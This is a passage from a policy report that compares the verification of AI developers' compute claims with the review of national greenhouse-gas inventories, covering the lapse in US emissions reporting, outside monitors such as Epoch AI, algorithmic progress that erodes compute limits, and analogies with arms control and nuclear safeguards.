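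Follow-up on recommendations is also weak. METR and Redwood Research, for example, had not verified OpenAI's claims about fixing the weaknesses they found. Under the Paris Agreement, the next review would normally check whether a country had carried out the previous review's recommendations.

Two years would be too long for AI companies to wait for that review. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, it will grow sixteenfold between two biennial reports. Colombia presented its 2021 emissions in November 2026, and an AI company's report with the same delay would describe the company as it was before the release of ChatGPT.

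More frequent reviews would need many more experts. With teams of eight, as in the climate reviews, reviewing ten developers every quarter would take 320 expert placements a year. Permanently embedded evaluators would be more efficient because they would already know the company's systems.

Secrecy is also a problem for the public session. Governments can discuss Colombia's forests openly, but a developer would not want to explain its next training run in front of its competitors. It could give the details to the evaluators in confidence and answer public questions only about their recommendations. The public would then learn that there was a problem and whether the company had fixed it, but not always what the problem was.

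### Does AI need a stronger second stage?

Review without penalties depends on the reporter wanting an accurate report, or at least not minding one. This is often true of countries reporting emissions. A country that corrects its wastewater figure upward suffers some embarrassment, but nobody fines it and no rival gains much. A developer that had secretly continued training during an agreed pause would gain an advantage over its rivals as long as nobody found out. It would therefore not answer reviewers' questions truthfully, and if they could see only declared sites, they would not find an undeclared one.

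Conditional promises would be particularly weak under Paris rules, which let countries decide for themselves whether the conditions on their targets have been met. If two companies each promised to pause training if the other did, either could resume by claiming that the other had cheated. Reviewers of an AI agreement would need the authority to decide whether the conditions had been met.

A second stage could start with adjustments like Kyoto's, applying the high default utilization suggested earlier to developers without logs. Suppose a developer reported a run of 9 × 10^24 operations based on an unsupported utilization of 30%. A regulator could recalculate it at 60% without having to prove fraud, and the adjusted figure of 1.8 × 10^25 would be above the EU's threshold.

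For larger problems, Kyoto's experience suggests taking away something the reporter values. Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international body certify countries' oversight of AI. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, or to export AI chips to them. Losing access to chips would matter to almost any developer, but it would be a much harsher penalty than Greece's loss of trading rights, so governments might hesitate to use it.

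The rules should define in advance what triggers the second stage, which the Paris committee has yet to do. For example, an inconsistency could count as significant if a declared figure differed from the reviewers' estimate by more than 30%, the EU's error margin. It could count as persistent if the developer had not explained it after two quarterly reviews. A case that met both conditions would move to the second stage without the developer's consent.

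Penalties could make companies less open with their evaluators. Kyoto reduced this risk by leaving decisions on penalties to the compliance committee. AI evaluators could similarly keep most of what they learned confidential and tell a separate penalty body only which recommendations a company had failed to carry out. The EU already has part of this penalty stage, because it can fine a developer for false answers, but it lacks a regular review that would refer cases for penalties.

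Canada's withdrawal suggests that a voluntary scheme or a treaty shouldn't start with harsh penalties, since the members with the most to hide can leave. Starting with review without penalties would probably attract more of those members and give reviewers time to learn what normal records look like. But it would be too slow for short-lived claims. OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days at most, and a Paris Agreement review gives a country a month just to comment on the draft. To check a pause like that, evaluators would have to be inside the company, with access to the job records, before it began.

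## How independent are outside monitors, and what happens when official reporting stops?

Expert review can improve a country's report only if the country submits one. In 2025 the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, stopped submitting its inventory, and researchers and campaign groups tried to fill the gap. Their experience is useful for verifying AI claims because outsiders already produce most of the public figures on AI computing power.

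### The missing US inventory

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had compiled a greenhouse gas inventory for the UN every year since 1997. It normally published a draft in January or February, took comments and submitted the final version by 15 April. In 2025 the EPA submitted nothing by the deadline, according to *Trump admin silent as UN deadline passes for reporting GHG emissions* (Chemnick, 2025). It had not fully published the draft either, although the outgoing Biden administration had completed it. Russia was the only other industrialized country with the same duty that failed to report that year, according to *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas* (Lyon, 2026).

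The final inventory did exist, and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), the campaign group where Lyon works, obtained it through a US Freedom of Information Act request. EDF posted it on 8 May, about three weeks after the deadline. *EPA Releases U.S. Greenhouse Gas Inventory in Response to EDF FOIA Request* reports that the group also received the supporting documents. Anyone could then read the figures, but they did not count as a submission, so UN reviewers had nothing to examine.

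The United States also notified the UN on 27 January 2025 that it was withdrawing from the Paris Agreement, and the exit took effect a year later (United Nations, official notice, *United States of America*, 2025). In January 2026, President Trump ordered a withdrawal from 66 international organizations and treaties, including the UN climate convention and the IPCC (World Resources Institute, *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC*, 2026). The exit from the convention takes effect on 27 February 2027, a year after the government notified the UN (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026).

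The duty to submit an inventory comes from the convention, so it still applied in April 2026, when the United States missed the deadline again. This time a freedom-of-information request could not have helped much, because the EPA had apparently not started the work. The law gives access to records that an agency has, but it cannot make the agency create new ones. Four sets of US records show the difference:

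| Record | What the government had | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory for 1990–2023 | A finished report that the EPA withheld | The report, through EDF |
| Companies' reports for 2024 | Data that the EPA did not publish on schedule | The data, through another campaign group |
| Inventory for 1990–2024 | Apparently nothing | An unofficial substitute from a university |
| Companies' reports for 2025 | Nothing complete, because the EPA postponed the deadline | Nothing yet |

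### What could the University of Maryland reproduce?

The University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability published a substitute inventory on 15 April 2026, the day the official one was due. *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States* (Desai, Camobreco and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the country emitted 6,205 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2024, almost exactly as much as in 2023. Forests and other land removed about 907 million tonnes, leaving net emissions of 5,299 million.

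The team used the EPA's methods, which the agency had documented in detail for decades, and kept the figures comparable with the earlier inventories. Several members, including lead author Mausami Desai, had worked on those inventories at the EPA. A team without that experience would probably have taken much longer.

The university could not replace the government's data collection. This matters less for carbon dioxide from fuel, which compilers can estimate from national energy statistics. Carbon dioxide made up nearly 80% of US emissions in 2023, and about 93% of it came from burning fossil fuels, according to CBS News' *The EPA didn't release its annual U.S. greenhouse gas emissions report* (2025). Carbon dioxide from fuel therefore made up roughly three-quarters of the total. But a federal agency also produces the energy statistics, so even this part of the inventory depends on the government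 continuing to collect and publish data.

For much of the remaining quarter, such as industrial gases and methane leaks, reports from individual facilities are more important, and some contain business secrets. The EPA calculated certain industrial estimates from confidential plant data and published only totals that concealed the individual plants (EPA, 2022). A university has no general right to see the plant data, so if the EPA stops publishing those totals, outsiders will need another way to estimate the emissions.

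Maryland's inventory also has no official status, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. A foreign government could use it to argue that the United States was missing a target, but American officials could reply that it was not their figure. Experts may still criticize the inventory, but the UN will not send a team to review it.

### The future of facility reporting

Facility reports come from the EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which generally covers sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year. *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (Barrett, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) puts the program's coverage at 85% to 90% of US emissions, including emissions from fuel that suppliers sell to others, such as gasoline for cars. Industries reported releasing 2.69 billion tonnes themselves in 2024, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *EIP Releases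 2024 Industrial Greenhouse Gas Data After Trump Halts Reporting Program*. This is about 43% of Maryland's national total. The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, also had to obtain these data under the Freedom of Information Act.

In September 2025, the EPA proposed ending reporting requirements for 46 categories of sources (EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026)). Parts of the oil and gas industry would stay in the program but not have to report until 2034. The proposal was still not final in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026).

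The EPA has postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 data twice, first from March to October 2026 and then to 10 March 2027. EPA (2026) explained that companies needed time to prepare their reports and that the agency needed time to consider the more than 50,000 comments on its proposal. Its reporting software was also not ready, and it has lost nearly a quarter of its staff since January 2025. On 22 October, EDF and the Environmental Integrity Project sued over the latest delay.

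An end to facility reporting would probably damage Maryland's inventory gradually. The United States produced inventories before the program existed, and one former EPA official told Chemnick that the agency already has plenty of emissions data for writing future regulations. But an inventory needs current data. Suppose an industry last reported emitting 10 kilograms of a gas per tonne of product, then cut that rate by 5% a year. After five years it would emit about 7.7 kilograms per tonne, and an inventory still using the old rate would overestimate the industry's emissions by 29%. Air measurements might reveal such an error for some gases, but they usually would not show which factories had changed.

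Some companies that must report their emissions want the program to continue. The National Security Archive (2026), a research group that collects government documents, obtained records of oil and gas companies defending the emissions database while pressing the EPA to weaken its methane rules. Official data can help them sell gas abroad, since the European Union plans to apply methane standards to imports from 2027. Their support makes repeal less likely but does not guarantee that the remaining data will be good.

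State programs could also preserve some data. Colorado used to rely on the EPA's software, but when that was not ready, the state made its own forms and kept its October deadline. New Jersey is more exposed because its rule for gas utilities refers to the federal measurement methods without naming a version, so the rule could become useless if the EPA repealed them. California's rule specifies the dates of the federal provisions it uses, which protects it from later changes (National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026)). A state AI law that borrowed another government's definition of training compute would need the same protection.

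### Which sources could AI monitors lose?

AI developers have no long series of official inventories that a university could continue. Outside monitors such as Epoch AI have to build their estimates from satellite images and from information that companies and governments publish for other reasons.

| Source | What monitors learn from it | Who could withhold it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
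| Company statements | Chip numbers, power and construction plans | The company | Estimates from visible equipment |
| Chip makers' accounts | Revenue, which analysts convert into chips | Chip makers could publish less detail | A rougher estimate of total sales |
| Building and air-quality permits | Generators, owners and planned buildings | State and local authorities | Older permits and satellite images |
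| Detailed commercial images | Cooling units and other equipment | Image sellers or the governments that license them | Sellers in other countries |
| Free Sentinel-2 images | Cleared land and new roofs | European authorities | Commercial images |

Many company statements are voluntary. The builder Crusoe disclosed the number of chips and power capacity at OpenAI's Abilene site in a report on its social and environmental impact. Epoch AI has also used Elon Musk's social media posts about the Colossus data centers. If companies stopped making such statements, Epoch could still estimate a site's power from its cooling units, but it would know much less about the chips. At the ratios for the four sites compared earlier, 200 megawatts could support from about 96,000 to 248,000 H100e.

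Chip makers' accounts are less likely to disappear, because publicly traded companies have to publish them. But the rules require revenue figures, not a list of chips and their buyers. If Nvidia stopped describing how its revenue divides among products and customers, Epoch's estimates of chip sales would become less reliable, and so would its data-center estimates, which rely partly on the sales data.

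Public access to permits depends on local practice. Epoch AI notes that some authorities do not publish them online, and some local officials in the United States have signed nondisclosure agreements with data-center developers. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to find ways to spare large data-center projects from full environmental reviews, which could leave fewer public documents about some sites. The effect on Epoch is probably modest, because the air-quality and building permits it uses mostly come from state and local authorities.

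Epoch buys many of its detailed images through SkyWatch, a marketplace, from companies including the American firm Vantor and Europe's Airbus. The US government can restrict what American satellite companies collect or sell for national security reasons. In March 2025 it temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to a US government service that supplied images from Vantor, then called Maxar. A monitor of AI data centers that relied only on American images would be vulnerable to a similar decision. Buying from companies in several countries reduces the risk. Epoch has also used drones to film some sites, though a country that wanted to hide a data center could easily ban drones.

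If companies and governments withheld everything they could, monitors would keep their archives and probably some foreign images. They could still notice a huge new building, but their estimates of its computing power would become less accurate as new types of chip appeared.

### How independent are the monitors?

A monitor can be independent of the organizations it checks in some ways but not in others. Five questions cover the main ones:

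- Could the organization being checked cut off the monitor's funding?
- Can the monitor get its data without that organization's help?
- Does it publish its methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work?
- Does it correct its errors publicly?
- Can it publish an unfavorable result without permission?

The table applies them to Maryland's inventory, Epoch AI and two other monitors. One is the air-sampling network of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency whose measurements revealed the rise in CFC-11. The other is SemiAnalysis, the research firm that sells its data-center model.

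| Question | Maryland | NOAA | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | University and outside supporters | US government | Grants and paid projects | Customers |
| Data | Mostly government data | Its own air samples | Public records, company data and purchased images | Partly satellite images |
| Methods | Published | Published | Mostly published | Model not public |
| Corrections | Public log | Revised data and papers | Public corrections | Outsiders cannot check the full model |
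| Publication | Decides for itself | A federal agency decides | Decides for itself, except where contracts limit it | Decides for itself, but sells much of its data |

NOAA and Maryland have opposite weaknesses. NOAA can measure a gas without asking any factory for data, but the federal government pays for the measurements. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal sought to eliminate the NOAA research office that runs the network, although Congress decides the budget. Maryland needs federal data to publish its inventory, but it does not need the EPA's money, and Center for Global Sustainability (2026) acknowledges outside financial supporters. Maryland's funding is still not entirely beyond the government's influence, because it is part of a public university, and public universities usually receive federal research grants for other work.

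Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability publishes the methods for its *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States* by chapter on its website, along with the data and a log of corrections. Epoch also explains its calculations and has described its mistakes, including those about Fairwater and Oracle's chips. This makes Epoch's figures easier to trust than those of SemiAnalysis, even if the SemiAnalysis model is just as accurate.

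Epoch's record on funding is more mixed. Its main early funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, but OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of mathematics problems for testing AI models. The contract prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open. The contract concerned a mathematics test and is not evidence that the data-center figures are biased. Still, a monitor that estimates OpenAI's computing power should disclose any payment from OpenAI as soon as it agrees to do the paid work.

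Monitors with better access often face more restrictions, as Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI show. Epoch can publish its estimate of an OpenAI data center without asking OpenAI, but it cannot inspect the chips. A verifier would benefit from both kinds of monitor, because Epoch's estimates could reveal a site missing from the list OpenAI gave its evaluators.

### What would make outside monitoring durable?

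Outsiders can take over compiling an inventory if the underlying data remain available, as Maryland did within a year. For AI, they can also build their own records of large data centers and estimate how many chips exist worldwide. For more detailed figures, they can only check what developers declare. If a developer declared 100,000 H100s at a site, a monitor could test whether the site had enough cooling equipment for them. Without the declaration, the monitor would have trouble arriving at that number and could not work out how many hours the chips spent on training.

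Freedom-of-information law would not provide this data today, because it applies to government records and the US government collects very few figures on AI companies' compute. The law also protects trade secrets. The EPA data became public because the government had first required companies to report it.

An AI reporting law could therefore specify in advance which figures are public. The US Clean Air Act does this for emissions data. Companies cannot keep that data confidential as trade secrets, although they can protect other information about their production. For AI, the public figures might include each large site's total chip capacity, while customers' names and job records stayed confidential. Companies could give a site's county instead of its exact location, as in ERCOT's latest request to developers in Texas.

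Researchers would still need the confidential records to test the totals. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyze confidential data in secure facilities and checks their results before release. A similar arrangement could let a university recalculate a country's compute without removing company records from the facility. The law could let an independent statistical body decide who gets access and require it to publish reasons for any refusal, so that the government couldn't block this work when it disliked the results.

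The duty to report also needs a secure legal basis. Congress created most of the EPA's program through instructions in annual spending bills in 2008 and 2009, and Chemnick reports that such instructions usually expire with the funding. A permanent law would be harder to abandon, especially if it set a fixed deadline and required companies to send copies of their reports to a second institution. The law could give researchers and other affected parties a clear right to sue if the responsible agency stopped collecting the data.

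## Where does the comparison with emissions fail?

Even with a permanent reporting law, AI verifiers would face problems that compilers of emissions inventories do not. Some come from the nature of computing, and others from how quickly AI changes and what developers gain by misreporting. Few of these problems affect a count of chips, but nearly all of them make it harder to verify a claim that nobody has trained a model above some limit.

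### Compute is an input, not the harm

Carbon dioxide warms the planet whoever emits it, so a country that cuts its emissions by 10 million tonnes reduces the harm by a fairly predictable amount. Training compute is a less reliable measure of harm, because a run of 5 × 10^25 operations might produce a model that forecasts the weather or one that helps people break into computer networks.

Baker and colleagues accept that even a perfectly verified cap on training needs a separate analysis to show that it addresses the danger. Scher and Thiergart use training compute as a stand-in partly because a better rule, such as approving only development that experts judge safe, is hard to define with today's understanding of AI safety.

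The harm also comes after training, often when the model is running on other machines. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have proposed a treaty banning training above a compute limit. Running a model for longer on a hard problem can also make it more capable, and this extra compute isn't counted in the training figure.

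Supporters of compute verification can reply that the compute figure is only a way to find the model. According to Baker and colleagues, much of the work under any rule is identifying which models, data and code a developer used, then testing them. This is a good reply if the tests work, but Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing models as in its early stages. This difference does not affect claims about amounts of compute, but a true claim to have stayed under a compute limit is weaker evidence of safety than meeting an emissions target is of reduced warming.

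### Nothing adds up the world's computing

CFC-11 from undeclared factories reached monitoring stations because the atmosphere mixes gas from every source. Computing leaves no equivalent trace, because the heat from chips disperses quickly and resembles the heat from any other electrical equipment.

A verifier looking for undeclared computing therefore has to search site by site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A hidden site of 0.1 megawatts would also resemble millions of ordinary commercial electricity customers.

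Atmospheric measurements help little in estimating carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, so compilers of emissions inventories rely on fuel supply statistics. Chip makers' records could play the same part for AI, and the comparison largely holds for new chips. But an old gap in chip records matters for longer than one in fuel records, because a hidden chip can be used for years, while a tonne of coal can be burned only once.

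The lack of a world total for compute mainly affects claims about how much compute a country has and claims that something did not happen. It matters much less for claims about a declared model's training compute, since even a perfect world total would not show how much went into one model.

### A limit that loses its meaning

A tonne of carbon dioxide released in 2029 will cause about as much warming as one released in 2026. But a fixed limit on compute allows more capable AI models over time, because developers keep improving their algorithms and training data. In energy, progress mostly has the opposite effect, because cheaper solar panels and more efficient engines make an emissions limit easier to keep.

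The speed of this progress is very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, then fitted this relationship:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The team estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training method. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The natural logarithm of the compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, a year, which is about a sixfold fall in compute.

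The result depends heavily on *k*. The fall is fourfold using the Llama 2 models alone and twentyfold using the Llama 3.1 models, and the team could not explain the difference. The full range is 1x to 50x.

Other researchers have measured slightly different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates 1.6x a year if data and model size stay fixed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, quotes three estimates between about 3x and 4x. One of the three, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the falling cost of running models, not training them, so the estimates agree less than they seem to.

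At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has reached each capability level with the least compute so far. The result depends on subjective weights for the levels. These models may also have learned from the outputs of stronger ones, so the estimate applies more to developers who are catching up than to those at the frontier.

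Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* found that the error bars of published estimates run from 1.1x to 300x. The main reason is a lack of data, since developers often do not disclose training compute and models soon score near the maximum on the tests.

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6x | Training with fixed data and model size |
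| *The Price of Progress* | About 3x | Running openly available models |
| Ho and colleagues | 6x (1x–50x) | The most capable models |
| Ho and colleagues | 9x (3x–40x) | The models with the most efficient methods |
| Epoch AI | 10x (2x–50x) | One researcher's best guess for all training |
| MIRI | 60x | The least compute used so far at each capability level |

Suppose governments ban training above 10^25 operations because of what a model trained with that many operations can do today. To keep blocking the same capability, they would have to lower the limit every year. The next table gives the limit after three years and the number of chips that could reach it in 90 days, using the chips from the earlier illustrative run (a peak of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilization).

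| Yearly fall | Limit after three years (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3x | 3.7 × 10^23 | 120 |
| 6x | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 |
| 10x | 10^22 | 3 |
| 60x | 4.6 × 10^19 | One chip for 1.3 days |

At 3x a year, the necessary cluster would fit in a shipping container after three years, and at 6x it would be about two servers. A higher limit would delay this. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals to ban training above 10^27 operations, which 320,000 of these chips would take 90 days to perform. After a little over three years at 3x, or just under two at 6x, the same capability would need only 10,000 chips, about the smallest site that satellites can reliably find.

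The most hopeful reply is that much of this progress may depend on large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that a few innovations account for most of the gains and help more as compute grows. Epoch AI reports that in one of the paper's experiments, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, a small hidden cluster would benefit less than the headline estimates suggest, and a ban on larger runs would itself slow progress.

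The experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, so the conclusions about frontier models depend on extrapolating another five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

Governments could also restrict the research that makes training cheaper. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would require some restrictions of this kind. Few people can advance the frontier, so other countries might notice if a government recruited them for a secret program. However, a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers would probably keep them out of a secret laboratory too. Watching researchers would also be much less useful if AI systems did the research.

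This problem concerns limits, not records. A declaration that a model took 10^25 operations remains accurate however much algorithms improve.

### Reports that arrive after the training run

The US inventory for 2024 was due in April 2026, more than 15 months after the year ended. The delay does little harm because warming depends on emissions that build up over decades.

AI computing changes much faster than emissions. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about elevenfold in two years. The largest site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 690,000 by April 2026. A report published that April with the same delay as the US emissions inventory would have shown the largest site at about one-seventh of its current size.

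Growth may slow. Epoch AI expected the largest site to have 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and 3.7 million in January 2028. That is a 3.4-fold increase in 18 months, whereas the earlier trend would give about sixfold. Growth could be faster than this, because Epoch may not have found every project that will open by then. Even at the slower rate, annual reports would be badly out of date.

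Reporting on AI development could be faster than reporting on emissions, because data centers record their work as it happens, while inventory compilers have to wait for energy statistics and farm surveys. The EU already requires developers to notify it within two weeks of crossing its threshold. Baker and colleagues think verifiers could make most checks several times faster, with costs rising roughly in proportion. Beyond a certain point, extra speed would achieve little, because governments might need days to decide how to respond.

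Counting chips every quarter would probably be often enough to check claims about capacity. Claims about a single training run or a pause need much more frequent checks, since a 90-day run could start and finish between two annual reports.

### One missed run can matter

A small source left out of an emissions inventory has little effect on the climate. The world emits more than 50 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, so an unreported cement plant that emits 500,000 tonnes would account for about 0.001% of the total. Even the entire unexplained gap in HFC-23 emissions is about 0.3%.

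A hidden cluster equivalent to 10,000 H100s would have been about 0.05% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but it could complete a training run three times the EU's compute threshold in 90 days. If that run produced a dangerous model, accurate reports on the other 99.95% of compute would do little to make up for the omission.

Such a violation would also be hard to undo. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett therefore doubts that a state could ever prove it had deleted every copy of a model. Verifiers would then have to monitor every cluster that could run the model, including many too small to train it.

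A treaty could compensate for missed violations by setting its limit well below the dangerous level. Suppose dangerous models currently need 10^26 operations to train and the treaty bans training runs above 10^24. A cheat would have to exceed the limit a hundredfold to train one, which would be much harder to hide than a small violation. But algorithmic progress would eliminate this margin in about four years if training efficiency improved 3x a year, or in two and a half years at 6x. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so Barnett argues for a conservative limit.

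### Secrets and reasons to exaggerate

Emissions rules can tolerate some secrecy. For example, countries leave fuel used in multilateral military operations out of their national totals, and the effect on the world total is small. An AI agreement could not easily leave out military data centers, because one of them might contain enough chips for a forbidden training run. Even a state with no such data center would have to convince its rivals that it had none. States believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure, a general problem that Harack and colleagues call the "transparency-security tradeoff".

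AI companies' motives are also harder to predict. A country with an emissions target usually looks better with a low figure. An AI developer might want to report a low figure to a regulator but a high one to investors, customers and potential engineering recruits. Governments face a similar choice between looking compliant and looking powerful. A verifier therefore cannot assume that most errors are in the same direction. The high default utilization suggested earlier would guard against understatement, but not against a company claiming more chips than it had.

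Companies can also exaggerate their good behavior. Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading AI companies have sometimes fallen short of their commitments to invest in safety. If a company said it used a fifth of its compute for safety research, the main risk would be that it had overstated that share.

Overstatement is generally easier to catch than concealment. Baker and colleagues point out that if a rule requires a company to do certain work, a verifier only has to confirm that the work took place and doesn't need to search for hidden sites. Similarly, a company can show an inspector the chips it claims to have, but it can't show that it has no others. Concealment is therefore the more serious problem, especially for claims about what chips are doing.

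### Where AI is easier to check

AI chips come from far fewer sources than greenhouse gases, which come from more than a billion vehicles and countless boilers, farms and landfills. A few companies make the chips, and they depend on a single supplier, ASML, for the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

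Relatively few developers and governments would have to take part, too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, once major supercomputing powers, now play marginal roles in AI supercomputers. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI compute, while the UN climate convention has almost 200 parties.

The largest sites are also conspicuous and expensive. According to Epoch AI, they use as much power as small cities, although they can be built on empty land in under two years. The chips alone can cost billions of dollars. Few organizations could finance such a site, and most would leave evidence such as contracts, loans and construction work.

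These advantages are greatest for the largest training runs. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that developers will learn to split training among distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. Chips will also spread to more owners as production grows. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips while most are still in large data centers.

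### Do other kinds of verification fit better?

Inventories mainly verify totals. For one forbidden run by a determined rival, most AI verification researchers look instead to arms control and nuclear safeguards.

Negotiators of arms control treaties assume that the other side may cheat. Harack and colleagues say new ways of checking missiles helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty possible. Secretary of State George Shultz, who supported the treaty, told US lawmakers in 1988, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification."

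Arms control also offers a better model than the Paris Agreement for handling suspicious evidence. A Paris review usually ends with another recommendation. Baker and colleagues describe a series of possible steps, starting with a discussion between the parties in a permanent commission of experts, as some arms treaties provide. If that failed, inspectors could examine the suspect site more closely or see normally confidential material. In an extreme case, they could demand that the operator switch off its chips during the investigation.

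The INF Treaty banned entire classes of missile, so finding a single banned missile after the deadline would have been good evidence of a violation. Finding an AI chip would not be, because most chips are used lawfully.

Nuclear safeguards are closer in this respect, since they let countries use nuclear material for peaceful purposes. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and the agency aims to detect the diversion of that much separated plutonium within about a month. A target amount and a detection deadline suit AI better than an annual total with a percentage error would. An AI agency could aim to detect, within weeks, enough unexplained chip-hours for one forbidden run.

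Harack and colleagues note that safeguards have also helped countries obtain civilian nuclear technology by reassuring suppliers that it would not go into weapons. Access to AI chips could similarly give countries a reason to accept verification.

The comparison with nuclear material also has limits. The figure of 8 kilograms for plutonium has stayed the same for decades, but an AI agency would have to keep lowering its equivalent as algorithms improved. AI models can also be copied, unlike plutonium. Harack and colleagues consider rules on computations a fundamentally new problem, because a state would have to prove what its chips had calculated as well as where they were.

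Financial auditing is a suitable model for checking many company claims. Auditors examine confidential records, test samples and publish an opinion without publishing the records themselves. They are also used to dealing with managers who exaggerate. An auditor could check a company's claim about how much compute it uses for safety research against its records of computing jobs and its cloud bills. The new Illinois law already requires independent audits of safety compliance.

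But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who have sometimes missed large frauds. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion that it had reported as cash turned out not to exist. If auditors can fail to notice that reported cash doesn't exist, they are even less likely to find a data center that a company never mentions. The United States and China would also be unlikely to trust each other's auditors, so inspections like the IAEA's would be a better starting point for an agreement between them.
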